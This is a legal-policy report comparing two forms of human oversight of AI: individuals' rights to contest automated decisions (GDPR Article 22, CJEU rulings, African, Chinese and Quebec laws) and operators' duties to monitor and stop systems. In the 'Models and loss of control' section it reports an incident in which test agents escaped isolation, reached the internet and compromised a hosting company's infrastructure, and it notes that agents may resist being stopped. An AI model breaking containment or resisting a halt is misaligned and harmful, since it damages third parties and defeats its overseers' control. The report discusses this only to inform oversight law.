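# Contesting AI decisions and controlling AI systems: two conceptions of oversight in AI law

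## What oversight of AI means in law

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system does, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. Many laws now require oversight, but it takes two quite different forms, and a country can have either without the other. Some laws give the person affected by a decision a right to oversight, so that someone refused a job or a loan by an AI system can insist that a human look at the case again. Other laws make oversight a duty of whoever builds or runs the system, who must monitor it, intervene when it goes wrong and keep the means to switch it off.

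### One rejected application

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a warehouse supervisor and gets 900 applications. It has bought a hiring tool from a software firm. The tool scores every application and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off, and nobody at the company reads those applications. One of the rejected applicants has ten years' experience and a two-year gap in her CV. The tool runs on a language model that the software firm rents from an AI developer, which sells access to the same model to thousands of other businesses.

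The case is fictional but close to real ones. During 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers it thought were probably using automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *what is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* (ADM stands for automated decision-making), most of them thought the rules on such decisions probably did not apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions. This suggests that some employers do not know what their own tools do, but the figure is not an estimate for employers in general, because the ICO chose employers whose websites or software suppliers already pointed to automation.

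Under a law that makes oversight a right, the applicant can require the company to have a person look at her application, listen to her account of the two-year gap and, if the tool got it wrong, reverse the rejection. This report uses *contest right* to mean a person's legal entitlement to have a human review, explain or reverse an automated decision about them. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The applicant's right covers only her own case, so if the tool marks down everyone with a gap in their CV, the others have to complain for themselves.

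Under a law that makes oversight a duty, the rejected applicant may have nothing to ask for. The software firm must design the tool so that people can supervise it. The logistics company must put a competent person in charge who monitors its scores, overrules it when it errs and can switch it off. This is *operator control*, a legal duty on those who build or run an AI system to monitor it, intervene in it and be able to stop it. The leading example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The company owes this duty whether or not anyone complains. It can also comply fully and switch the tool off in March without ever reopening the applicant's February rejection.

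### Who is who

The software firm is a *provider*, which develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. The logistics company is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Both terms come from the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their definitions. This report uses *operator* for both where the difference does not matter; the Act also applies that word to importers, distributors and product manufacturers. The applicant is an *affected person*, someone a system's output affects, whether or not she uses the system. The Act mentions affected persons, but none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers them, perhaps because the Act is organised around a product's supply chain.

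An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. The definition depends on what counts as "meaningful". The ICO separates tools that decide from tools that only support a human decider, and warns that employers sometimes use a support tool to decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, goes further. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, and that deployers should presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and expressly disclaims any legal interpretation.

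A *high-risk system* is an AI system that faces stricter legal duties because of its use. South Korea's term is "high-impact". Hiring tools are a standard example. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking among the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers both use the metaphor of a loop loosely to describe the human's position. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give it a causal meaning. A person is *in the loop* when the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person is *on the loop* when the process produces decisions by default, but they can prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

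Only a small difference in software separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop. If the hiring tool holds each rejection until a recruiter clicks "approve", she is in the loop, however routine the click has become. If the tool gives her an hour to veto a rejection before sending it, she is on the loop. A well-known engineering scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts approval and veto at neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, as though the machine had gained only a little more authority. Baum and Laux object that the human's role has changed in kind. For example, if the recruiter goes home early, the tool sends no rejections under the approval rule but sends all of them under the veto rule.

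Neither position guarantees that the person does any good. A recruiter who clicks "approve" hundreds of times without reading is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux therefore use "human overseer" only for someone on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, and who is well enough placed to reduce the risks substantially. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define, since nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

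A supervisor on the loop can act at different times. She might watch the scores live and stop a batch before the emails go out. She might read a week's logs afterwards and lower the cut-off. Or she might set a rule in advance that the tool may never reject anyone solely for a gap in their CV, and revise that rule as she sees how it works. Only live supervision lets her change an individual rejection before it takes effect, while reviewing logs and setting advance rules affect how the tool treats a whole run of applications. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may remain workable for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they act too quickly and at too large a scale for anyone to watch.

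Operator control puts a human on the loop, but a contest right usually does not put one in the loop, because it brings in a reviewer after the rejection has taken effect. The tool did not need this reviewer to reject the applicant, and the reviewer does not monitor the tool. The legal scholars Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, place such a reviewer *out of the loop*. They draw on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which gives the example of a credit card application that a system refuses at once and a human can review later. Baum and Laux's scheme has no obvious place for this reviewer, because it concerns people's involvement while a system runs. The supervisor who reads the logs afterwards corrects future decisions but does not change the original one.

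Data protection law can also require human involvement by prohibiting certain fully automated decisions. If the logistics company complies by having its recruiters read every low-scoring application and judge it for themselves, applicants lose their right to contest because the decision is no longer automated. Operator control still applies. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reports in *Employment Spotlight* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a human in the loop does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class. The type and degree of human involvement count only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work that a human has already completed. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool whose rankings and scores are a primary input for the people who decide remains high-risk.

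### Two lines of descent

Contest rights grew out of data protection. The EU's version descends directly from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and Lazcoz and de Hert trace the reasoning behind that article through the Commission's drafts. In 1990 the Commission worried that powerful institutions would make decisions about people based solely on their "data shadow", and so deprive them of any influence on the outcome. The remedy resembles what due process has long required of courts and public authorities, which is to hear the person's side and let her challenge the result. Scholars nicknamed the article the Kafkaesque provision, after Kafka's novel The Trial, in which Joseph K. cannot get a clear explanation from the authority that has arrested him.

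The drafts also record the Commission's fear, in 1992, that decision-makers would give too much weight to sophisticated software and abdicate their own responsibility. Lazcoz and de Hert think this is the more important reason for involving humans. They argue that an individual right assumes people can contest decisions effectively, and that the evidence is against this. In their view, human intervention should instead help to make organisations answer for what their systems do. The history of the right therefore already included an early form of the case for a duty on the operator.

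Operator control comes mainly from product and machine safety. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces it through three kinds of machinery. In 1893 the United States Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control the train's speed. An escalator has a red stop button that anyone present may press. At a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it should prevent, so the law requires trained staff and an orderly shutdown. None of these rules depends on a complaint from an injured person. Perez notes that the analogy is limited because a sufficiently capable AI agent can work against the mechanism that should stop it, whereas a train resists stopping only through momentum.

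Recent definitions tend to treat oversight as a safety measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention by humans to mitigate risk sufficiently. The European Data Protection Supervisor likewise describes an operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Neither definition gives the applicant a claim of her own.

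### Five questions for comparing laws

Statutes use different terms for oversight, so it is safer to compare them by what they do. They differ in who holds the entitlement or duty, what triggers it, what it applies to (a decision, a system or a model), when it operates, and what remedy follows.

| Question | Contest right | Operator control |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The affected person holds an entitlement against the deployer | The provider and the deployer carry a duty |
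| What triggers it? | An automated decision with serious effects on someone, and usually that person's request | The supply or use of a system that the law covers; signs of risk then call for intervention |
| What does it act on? | One decision | A system, or in some laws a model |
| When does it operate? | Usually after the decision has taken effect | From design onwards, for as long as the system runs |
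| What remedy follows? | An explanation, a fresh look or a reversal, for one person | A correction, an override or a shutdown, for everyone whom the system touches from then on |

Actual statutes mix these pure types, and their answers can be less complete than they appear. Perez asks four narrower questions about any power to stop a machine: what interruption is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. For example, a law can require the logistics company to have a stop button for its hiring tool without specifying how many bad rejections justify pressing it.

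### Models and loss of control

What a law acts on matters for the language model inside the hiring tool, because under the AI Act a model is not by itself an AI system. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a model becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A *general-purpose model* is one that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into many products. The AI developer in the hiring case is the provider of such a model and has no knowledge of the applicant.

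A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually identify one by the amount of computing power used to train it. The AI Act does not define the term. The closest concepts in the European Commission's text are "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the "systemic risk" specific to those capabilities. Developers of frontier models may publish a *frontier framework*, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their models.

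*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and they cannot readily regain it. A defective hiring tool that scores people badly is not an example, because the company can turn it off. Perez recounts a July 2026 incident that comes much closer. During an internal test of hacking ability at the AI developer OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

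A contest right does not apply to an event like this, because no machine made a decision about a person. The law could instead impose a *halt duty*, an obligation to stop a model or system, or to keep the ability to stop it.

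## The right to have a person review an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the model for most contest rights, first gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions at all. It then lists three exceptions, and only people who fall under an exception get the right to have a person review the decision.

### What Article 22 covers

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), split the opening rule into three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The warehouse rejection easily meets the last condition. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example, along with the automatic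 refusal of an online credit application.

Most of the difficulty with Article 22 lies in the word "solely". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that EU data protection authorities treat a decision as outside Article 22 only if the human involvement is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An Austrian court recently looked for practical signs of this, such as staff training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and discussion of the outcome with the person concerned. As Shoosmiths point out, organisations therefore have an incentive to add a person to the process so that Article 22 does not apply. EU law addresses this for platform workers, such as delivery riders. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel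 Europe's Digital Safeguards*, notes that the Platform Work Directive provides for human review even of decisions that a system merely supported.

An organisation may still decide by machine alone in three situations: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The logistics company would struggle to use any of these exceptions. No statute authorises its tool, and consent means little if the alternative is not to apply. The company would also struggle to show that automation is necessary for a contract, because people could read the 900 applications, even though that is a lot of reading.

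Where the contract or consent exception applies, the company must at least give the applicant human intervention, a chance to state her view, and a way to contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same minimum from any national law that authorises automated decisions. The applicant can therefore demand a review under Article 22 only if the company was entitled to automate the decision. If it was not, the rejection was unlawful, and she can instead complain to the regulator or claim compensation.

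### A prohibition or a right to invoke

This assumes that Article 22 forbids automated decisions unless an exception applies. The wording also allows a weaker reading, under which the right has no effect until a person invokes it. The company could then let its tool reject people until somebody objected, and applicants who never found out about the tool would have no protection.

Article 22's place in the GDPR supports the weaker reading. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, observes that it is one of the "rights of the data subject", most of which have no effect until someone exercises them. The human rights lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, describes its 1995 predecessor as a right to opt out and calls Article 22 an "opt out rule". The exceptions support the stronger reading, because one of them requires explicit consent, which would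 be strange if silence were enough to make an automated decision lawful.

The CJEU adopted the stronger reading in SCHUFA, four days before Shany's essay appeared. It held that Article 22 lays down a "prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if no individual invokes it. The Court addressed the point in barely two sentences, but its ruling settles the question for EU law. A regulator can therefore act against the logistics company before any applicant complains, and the company must check whether an exception applies before it starts using the tool.

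On this reading, Article 22 gives the applicant a right and the deployer a duty. The duty concerns whether a machine may decide alone. It does not require operator control, since a company that satisfies an exception has no obligation under Article 22 to monitor the tool or be able to stop it.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to businesses such as banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal what went into the calculation or how each element was weighted. It added that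 its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

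The Court mainly argued that OQ would otherwise fall into a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court therefore treated the scoring itself as a decision, which made SCHUFA answerable for it.

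A bank employee may well have signed the refusal, but the Court did not ask whether that employee's involvement was meaningful. It treated the scoring as the automated step and considered the bank's behaviour only as evidence of how seriously the score affected OQ. A firm that sold candidate scores to employers could be in the same position as SCHUFA if employers nearly always rejected low scorers.

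The ruling sets no threshold for how much reliance on a score is enough. Reliance in "almost all cases" qualifies, but it is unclear whether reliance in half of them would. The case also involved a chain of three parties, so it is less certain that the Court's reasoning covers an employer that runs its own tool and has its own recruiters confirm the results, although the concern about circumvention is much the same.

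### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the company must explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what went wrong. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, cited trade secrecy and told her little about it, and the information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

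An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained itself properly, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. He thought the firm should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

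The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation, although Article 22 does not mention one. The Court found the right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It reasoned that the main purpose of this information is to let them state their view and contest the result. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

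The Court suggested that an explanation might be enough if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the hiring case, the company might tell the applicant that she would have passed the cut-off if her CV had not shown a two-year gap. This would be more useful to her than the weights of a language model because it identifies what she needs to answer, though it would not show her whether the company's account was true.

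An applicant who wants to check the explanation she receives may need a regulator or a judge. Under the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, a company that claims trade secrecy, or says that an explanation would expose other people's data, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents Austria from applying a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Checking an explanation could still take years of litigation, as CK's dispute began before October 2019 and the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

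### Whether the digital omnibus has changed Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package's AI provisions became law in the summer of 2026, but the GDPR changes were still proposals as of mid-November 2026. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described them as proposals on 17 November.

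The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22's opening rule and relax the contract exception. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, read it the same way. For the logistics company, the contract exception matters most. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so it would no longer be enough to object that someone could read the 900 applications. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, EDRi's policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), warned that a business could then justify automation simply by designing its service around it.

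The member states seem to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and the summaries in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* include no change to Article 22. Parliament could still revive the proposal. Negotiations with the Council begin only once MEPs agree a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy.

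Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposed. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced the British version of Article 22. Shoosmiths explain that the old conditions now apply only to decisions based on sensitive data. For other data, a company may rely on almost any ordinary legal ground for processing, including its own legitimate interests, but it must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. A British logistics company could therefore let the tool reject applicants without a special exception, as long as a person reviewed the rejections that applicants challenged. Parliament has largely removed the prohibition but kept the right to contest, which shows that the right can exist without the prohibition.

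### Three forms of the right

Shany and the paper *The right to human decision* both distinguish three things lawmakers might mean by a right to a human decision: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of machine decision-making beforehand, and a ban on machines making certain kinds of decisions. Laws often combine these. The GDPR, for example, prohibits some automated decisions, with exceptions, and lets people contest decisions made under two of those exceptions.

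A right to contest is the cheapest option for the logistics company, which can let the tool process all 900 applications and assign a recruiter only to the few rejections that are challenged. The applicant has to know that a machine rejected her and decide that a challenge is worth the trouble. She also has to make it before the company fills the job, because a successful challenge makes her a candidate again but can't give her a job that someone else already has.

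With a right to opt out, the applicant could tick a box on the application form to request a human reader. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists a similar right to choose a human over a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. The applicant would avoid the tool before it could harm her, but she would have to choose without knowing how it treats gaps in a CV. She might also suspect that ticking the box marks her as difficult. The company would need to run two selection processes and compare candidates across them, which is hard to do fairly if the recruiter rates candidates higher or lower than the tool does.

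Excluding machines from a decision requires no action from the applicant. Shany traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. Article 22 likewise bars machines only from deciding alone, so the company may still show scores to a recruiter who makes a genuine decision. A complete exclusion would ban the scores as well. In principle, a person would then read every application, but a company with 900 applications and two recruiters might close the advert after the first 100. The recruiter might also penalise career gaps even more heavily than the tool does.

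### Why involve a person at all

When the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban published *The Right to Contest AI* in 2021, proposals in the United States relied mainly on rules set in advance for whole systems. Kaminski and Urban argue that people also need an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process.

The case for human review rests partly on accuracy. The tool can detect a two-year gap but not the reason for it, and the applicant is the person most likely to know that the company has misread her history. Dignity also gives her a claim to review, even if her explanation doesn't change the decision. According to Shany, these laws reflect both the old worry about "data shadows" and a concern that machines decide without empathy. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues on grounds of dignity that humans should keep the "final say or review" in areas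 such as employment and credit. A human final say would prevent the tool from rejecting anyone on its own, whereas review would let it reject people before a person considered their cases.

Accountability is another reason to have a person review the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the duty to give reasons developed largely to restrain human deciders, who care about their reputation and their colleagues' approval, and who dislike being overruled. A hiring tool has no such concerns, so requiring it to give reasons does not restrain it in the same way. If that is right, the applicant gains more from a named recruiter who has to defend the rejection than from a well-written explanation of the score.

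Article 22 does not guarantee all of this. Kaminski and Urban classify contest procedures by whether the law sets precise rules or a loose standard, and by whether it provides only a process or also substantive grounds on which a challenge should succeed. Article 22 sets a loose standard and provides only a process. It does not specify how closely the recruiter must review the application or when she must change the result, so she could read the application properly, agree with the tool and let the result stand.

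Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, doubts that a general right to a human decision is justified. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state, he considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to third parties. He finds that none supports a general right. People also make mistakes, and many decide without giving a hearing. A recruiter who skims a CV and never replies treats the applicant with no more dignity than an automated tool does. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A tool is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, about one in five of the people it gives a 20% chance of succeeding would succeed.

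His objection is strongest against opting out and exclusion, which replace the machine with a person who may be worse. It is weaker against a right to contest, because the tool still makes the first decision and a person reviews a few cases, often with information the tool never had. Whether reviewers use that information well is an empirical question. If they mostly defer to the tool or overrule it at random, much of the argument that review improves accuracy fails.

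Calibration also can't fully replace contesting. If one in five applicants with a 20% score would have made a good supervisor, the tool can be perfectly calibrated and still reject all of those who would have done well. The applicant may be one of them, and knowing that the tool is right on average doesn't help her show it. In hiring, the company never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, so it has little evidence on whether its low scores are calibrated unless it hires some low scorers anyway.

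Huq's alternative would in practice depend on the operator. An applicant cannot measure a tool's calibration from her own rejection, so someone with access to thousands of results would have to test and correct the tool, which is close to operator control. An applicant who wants to explain a two-year gap would still need a person to listen to her explanation.

*The right to human decision* warns that hybrid decision-makers will blur the distinction between human and machine. Suppose the recruiter handling the applicant's challenge asks a language model to summarise the application and draft a reply, then reads both and signs the reply. She has the authority to change the outcome, as the test for meaningful involvement requires, but the test does not specify how much of the reading she may leave to the model.

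## How the review right spread to data protection laws outside Europe

Suppose the logistics company also needs supervisors in Johannesburg, Nairobi, Lagos, Shanghai, Montreal and Los Angeles, and runs the same tool on their applications. All six cities have rules on automated decisions that resemble Article 22 in some way, but the rules would give a rejected applicant quite different rights. In Lagos she could insist that a human intervene. In Johannesburg she could make her case, but the statute does not require a human to read it. In Los Angeles the company might not owe her a review.

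More governments have endorsed human review than have legislated for it. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as supporters of human review, and cites the AI ethics guidelines that many governments have adopted. Statutes matter more to a rejected applicant because she cannot enforce a guideline.

### Copied wording

The most direct evidence of borrowing is the wording of the statutes. Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* grants the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision in the same order as Article 22 of the GDPR and in nearly the same words.

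Kenya's drafters worked from two European models. Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act*, in the official text published by Kenya Law, opens with a close copy of the main rule and exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It takes its procedure from section 14 of Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018*. Both statutes require the company to tell the person in writing, "as soon as reasonably practicable", that the decision was solely automated. The person can then ask the company to "reconsider the decision" or to take a new one that is not solely automated. The British procedure covered only decisions that some law required or authorised, whereas Kenya applied it to every solely automated decision with legal or significant effects.

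The Kenyan copy also seems to contain a drafting error. Under the British section, a person had one month from the notice to make a request. The Kenyan section lets her make it "after a reasonable period", which literally requires her to wait, though the drafters presumably meant "within a reasonable period".

The right was already spreading before the GDPR. South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA) is three years older, and its section 71 follows Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Like the directive, section 71 covers profiles of a person's work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. It also keeps the directive's exception for a contract decision that gave the person what she had asked for.

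Kenya turned some of the GDPR's non-binding advice into binding requirements. Recital 71 of the GDPR advises companies to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and to reduce errors and discrimination. Kenya put similar requirements into its 2021 data protection regulations, as the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *AI Guidance Note* (2026) explains. A Kenyan company that makes fully automated decisions must meet these requirements whether or not anyone complains, so a law about individual rights now also requires some operator control.

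Wording shared with European law shows where a statute came from, but not why a legislature wanted it. According to the Ministry of Sports, Culture and Heritage's *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, the Kenyan bill followed the EU's path, but the government hurried it through because of public concern about Huduma Namba, a scheme to register the population. Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* reports that Nigeria needed a new law before it could roll out a national digital identity programme. Local politics seem to have determined when both countries legislated, though much of the content came from European law.

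Quebec may have taken the right from Europe less directly. The Canadian law firm Torys (2022) described the province's rule as following regulators in Europe, South America and elsewhere. Lawyers also continue to borrow from European law after a law has passed. *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025), a guide to hiring tools by the Nigerian law firm Templars, uses a commentary on the GDPR to explain what "solely automated" means.

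### Adequacy decisions

A country can also have a commercial reason to copy EU data protection law. EU companies may send personal data freely to a country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. The CJEU has interpreted this to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own. A government that wants its outsourcing firms to handle European data therefore gains from having a law similar to the EU's.

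This probably helps to explain why so many countries have GDPR-style laws, but it explains the review right less well, because a country can evidently get an adequacy decision without one. The Commission gave Japan an adequacy decision in January 2019, although Japanese law contained no general right against automated decisions. It reasoned that the European company that had collected the data would typically make any automated decision itself, so EU law would still protect the person. Canada and New Zealand also hold adequacy decisions, and their national private-sector laws have no such right either.

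The Commission had also not recognised South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria or China by the end of 2025. Kenya opened talks in 2024, almost five years after it passed its law. Hope of recognition may still have influenced the drafters, because copying all of the EU's rules is safer than guessing which ones the Commission will insist on. If so, they copied the review right with the rest, without the Commission having to demand it.

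Nigeria has also copied the adequacy mechanism. Under section 42 of its Act, the Nigerian regulator can judge whether another country's law is adequate, and must consider, among other things, whether people there have enforceable rights. It may also rely on a foreign authority's adequacy decision. Nigeria could therefore pass European expectations on to its own trading partners, although Japan's case shows that a test for enforceable rights need not include the review right.

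### Convention 108+ and multinational companies

Countries outside Europe may join Convention 108, the data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The 1981 text had no right against automated decisions, but a 2018 protocol added one. The amended treaty, known as Convention 108+, entitles a person not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This wording does not expressly require a human reviewer.

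The treaty cannot have obliged any of the governments behind these six laws to act, because South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, China, Canada and the United States had not joined it when the laws were written. It may matter more for Uruguay, Argentina and Mauritius, which have ratified the protocol, but its legal force was limited even for them because the protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect in 2025. The treaty may also have served as a drafting model for countries that never joined, but this is hard to tell because the GDPR has similar wording.

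Multinational companies could also spread the right without any new law, by giving all their users what the GDPR requires for Europeans. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect, and it depends on one worldwide standard being cheaper than several. Microsoft took a similar step in May 2018, when it extended the GDPR's main rights to its consumers everywhere. It named the rights to know what data it held, correct it, delete it and take it elsewhere, but not the right to human review of decisions.

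That omission has a plausible economic reason. Once a company has built a deletion button, serving another user costs almost nothing, but every review takes somebody's time. The logistics company might well use the same explanation screen in Lagos and Lisbon, but it would save money by employing reviewers only where the law required them.

### Six laws compared

The laws restrict the company to different degrees before anyone complains. The table puts the strictest at the top.

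| Law | Form of the right | Operative words | Is a human reviewer guaranteed? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, POPIA, s. 71 | Prohibition with exceptions | "may not be subject to a decision" | No, only a chance to make representations | 1 July 2020 |
| Nigeria, Data Protection Act, s. 37 | Prohibition with exceptions, or a right to invoke | "obtain human intervention" | Yes | 2023 |
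| Kenya, Data Protection Act, s. 35 | Prohibition with exceptions, or a right to invoke; also notice and reconsideration | "reconsider the decision" | Yes, on the regulator's reading | 25 November 2019 |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 24 | Right to refuse, and to an explanation | "right to refuse" | Not expressly | 1 November 2021 |
| California, privacy regulations, §§ 7200 and 7220–7222 | Right to opt out, with exceptions | "replace human decisionmaking" | Only if the company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | 1 January 2026, with compliance by 1 January 2027 |
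| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, s. 12.1 | Notice, reasons on request and a hearing by staff | "submit observations" | A person hears her but need not decide again | 22 September 2023 |

South Africa's law has the most plainly worded prohibition. According to *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, most of the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) took effect in July 2020, and section 71 applies to a bank that profiles loan applicants. In Johannesburg, the logistics company could try to rely on the section's exception for contracts, but it would then have to let the applicant make representations and give her enough information about the tool's logic to do so. The section has no exception for consent. It also covers decisions about "him, her or it", so a small haulage firm could invoke it if an automated system refused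 it credit.

Nigeria's and Kenya's data protection laws use Article 22's phrase, a right "not to be subject" to a decision, so they share its ambiguity. The CJEU resolved that ambiguity in SCHUFA, but its rulings do not bind Nigerian or Kenyan courts.

Kenya's statute took effect on 25 November 2019, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Kenya*. The country's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, takes the stricter view and tells companies to ensure that no significant decision is automated without meaningful human involvement. It also expects them to notify people and offer review when a decision has been automated. In one of its fictional examples, an insurer automatically declines claims that its model classes as likely fraud. The insurer must explain the main factors and have a qualified person examine the claim afresh before it communicates a final decision.

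The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) lets companies automate decisions, but a person significantly affected by one may then request "clarification" and refuse to let the company decide by machine alone. China Justice Observer, a legal website, translates the Chinese term for "clarification" as "explanations", which sounds more useful. The law has applied since 1 November 2021 (Creemers and Webster, 2021). South Korea adopted a comparable right to refuse in 2023.

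The Chinese right is stronger than the European one in that Article 24 has no exception for contracts or consent, but weaker in that it does not set out what should happen after a person refuses an automated decision. If a job applicant refuses one, the company could have a recruiter read the application, or perhaps simply close the file. Article 24 also requires companies to keep automated decisions transparent and their results fair, even if no one makes a request, and forbids using them to charge people unreasonably different prices.

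Section 12.1 of Quebec's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993) lets companies make fully automated decisions, but a company must tell the person affected that it has done so no later than when it tells them the result. If the person asks, the company must disclose the data it used, its reasons and the principal factors in the decision. It must also give the person a chance to present observations to an employee "in a position to review the decision", though the section does not expressly require that employee to reconsider it.

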